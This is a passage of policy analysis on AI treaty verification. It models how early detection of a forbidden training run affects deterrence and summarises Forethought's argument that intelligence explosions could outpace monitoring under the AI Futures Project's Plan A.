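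### How timing affects deterrence

In the simplest model, a state will not cheat if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

This condition contains no dates. It treats detection on day 10 and detection a year after the run as equally useful, provided the penalty is the same. To include timing, let d be the chance that monitors detect the run at any time, and q the chance that they detect and stop it before it ends. An interrupted run keeps a share s of the gain, because of its checkpoints. With a gain G and a penalty P, cheating does not pay if

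d × P > G × (1 − q × (1 − s))

Early detection therefore helps in two ways, since it leads to the penalty and reduces the violator's gain. The table shows how large the penalty must be, as a multiple of that gain.

| Chance of detection | Always after the run | Always midway, half the gain kept | Always midway, no gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

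If monitors would probably miss the run, catching it early makes little difference. At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least four times the gain to deter cheating, however early monitors notice. At 90%, a small penalty is enough if the run is stopped midway and the cheater keeps no useful checkpoint.

Timing matters even more if other states cannot impose a large penalty. Suppose the largest credible penalty is worth half the gain from cheating. Even certain detection after the run would then fail to deter, whereas a 70% chance of stopping the run with nothing kept would be enough. A finished model could also make its owner harder to punish, by strengthening its economy or armed forces. The formula assumes that a government weighs gains and penalties calmly, which it may not do if it believes its rival is about to cheat.

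### Are days fast enough?

Most treaty proposals aim to detect a forbidden run within weeks or months. Shavit's scheme, for example, is meant to detect a run within a month or two after it ends, and Wasil and colleagues ask for a warning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Such timetables rest on the assumption that a forbidden model gives its owner an advantage only gradually. That is plausible if the violator has few chips, because running the model widely and training better ones would both take a long time.

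*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, argues that detection within days could be too slow. It criticises Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China stop improving AI software around 2030 but keep building chips. The paper warns of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems do the next round of research faster.

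The argument rests on two estimates from the AI Futures Project. In its scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project also estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. With k times the computing power, the speed-up is therefore

5^(log₁₀ k)

The table starts from an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. The last column replaces the factor of five with a factor of two, to show how much the results depend on this factor.

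| Year | Computing power compared with 2030 | Duration at a factor of 5 | Duration at a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 3 months |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 23 days |

Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and an international consortium bans the ones it considers too dangerous to use. A violator could make matters worse by applying all the banned algorithms at once.

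Forethought also explains why an interruption halfway through the explosion might come too late. The violator could keep copying its latest weights and research results elsewhere from the beginning, so it would have a head start in rebuilding if its rivals destroyed its data centres. A government that detected the violation immediately but deliberated for a few days could lose as much time as one with slow sensors. Plan A's solution is to let each side shut down the other's chips by withholding "continue" messages, and to threaten to destroy data centres. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out that threat, because it would wreck much of their own economies too.

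This view depends on AI systems being able to do AI research almost without people, and on the violator controlling a large part of an enormous stock of chips. Forethought itself acknowledges that without such a stock, a lack of computing power might prevent a software-driven explosion. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade, but that estimate is for a violator with only a few hidden chips, so the two time scales do not contradict each other. A state that secretly misused its large, declared data centres could move much faster than one that relied on a hidden data centre. Monitors can install the fastest sensors at declared sites, but Forethought expects a determined state to attack the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of AI systems to search for weaknesses.

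How quickly monitors must detect a hidden run depends partly on what the agreement limits. Forethought leans towards stopping the construction of chips and chip factories first, and letting software improve slowly. With fewer chips in the world, an intelligence explosion would take longer and monitors would have more time to notice it. But better software can leak to hidden projects, which could then do more with the chips they have. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but points out that states could resume building chips later, whereas they would find it hard to destroy a huge stock they already had.
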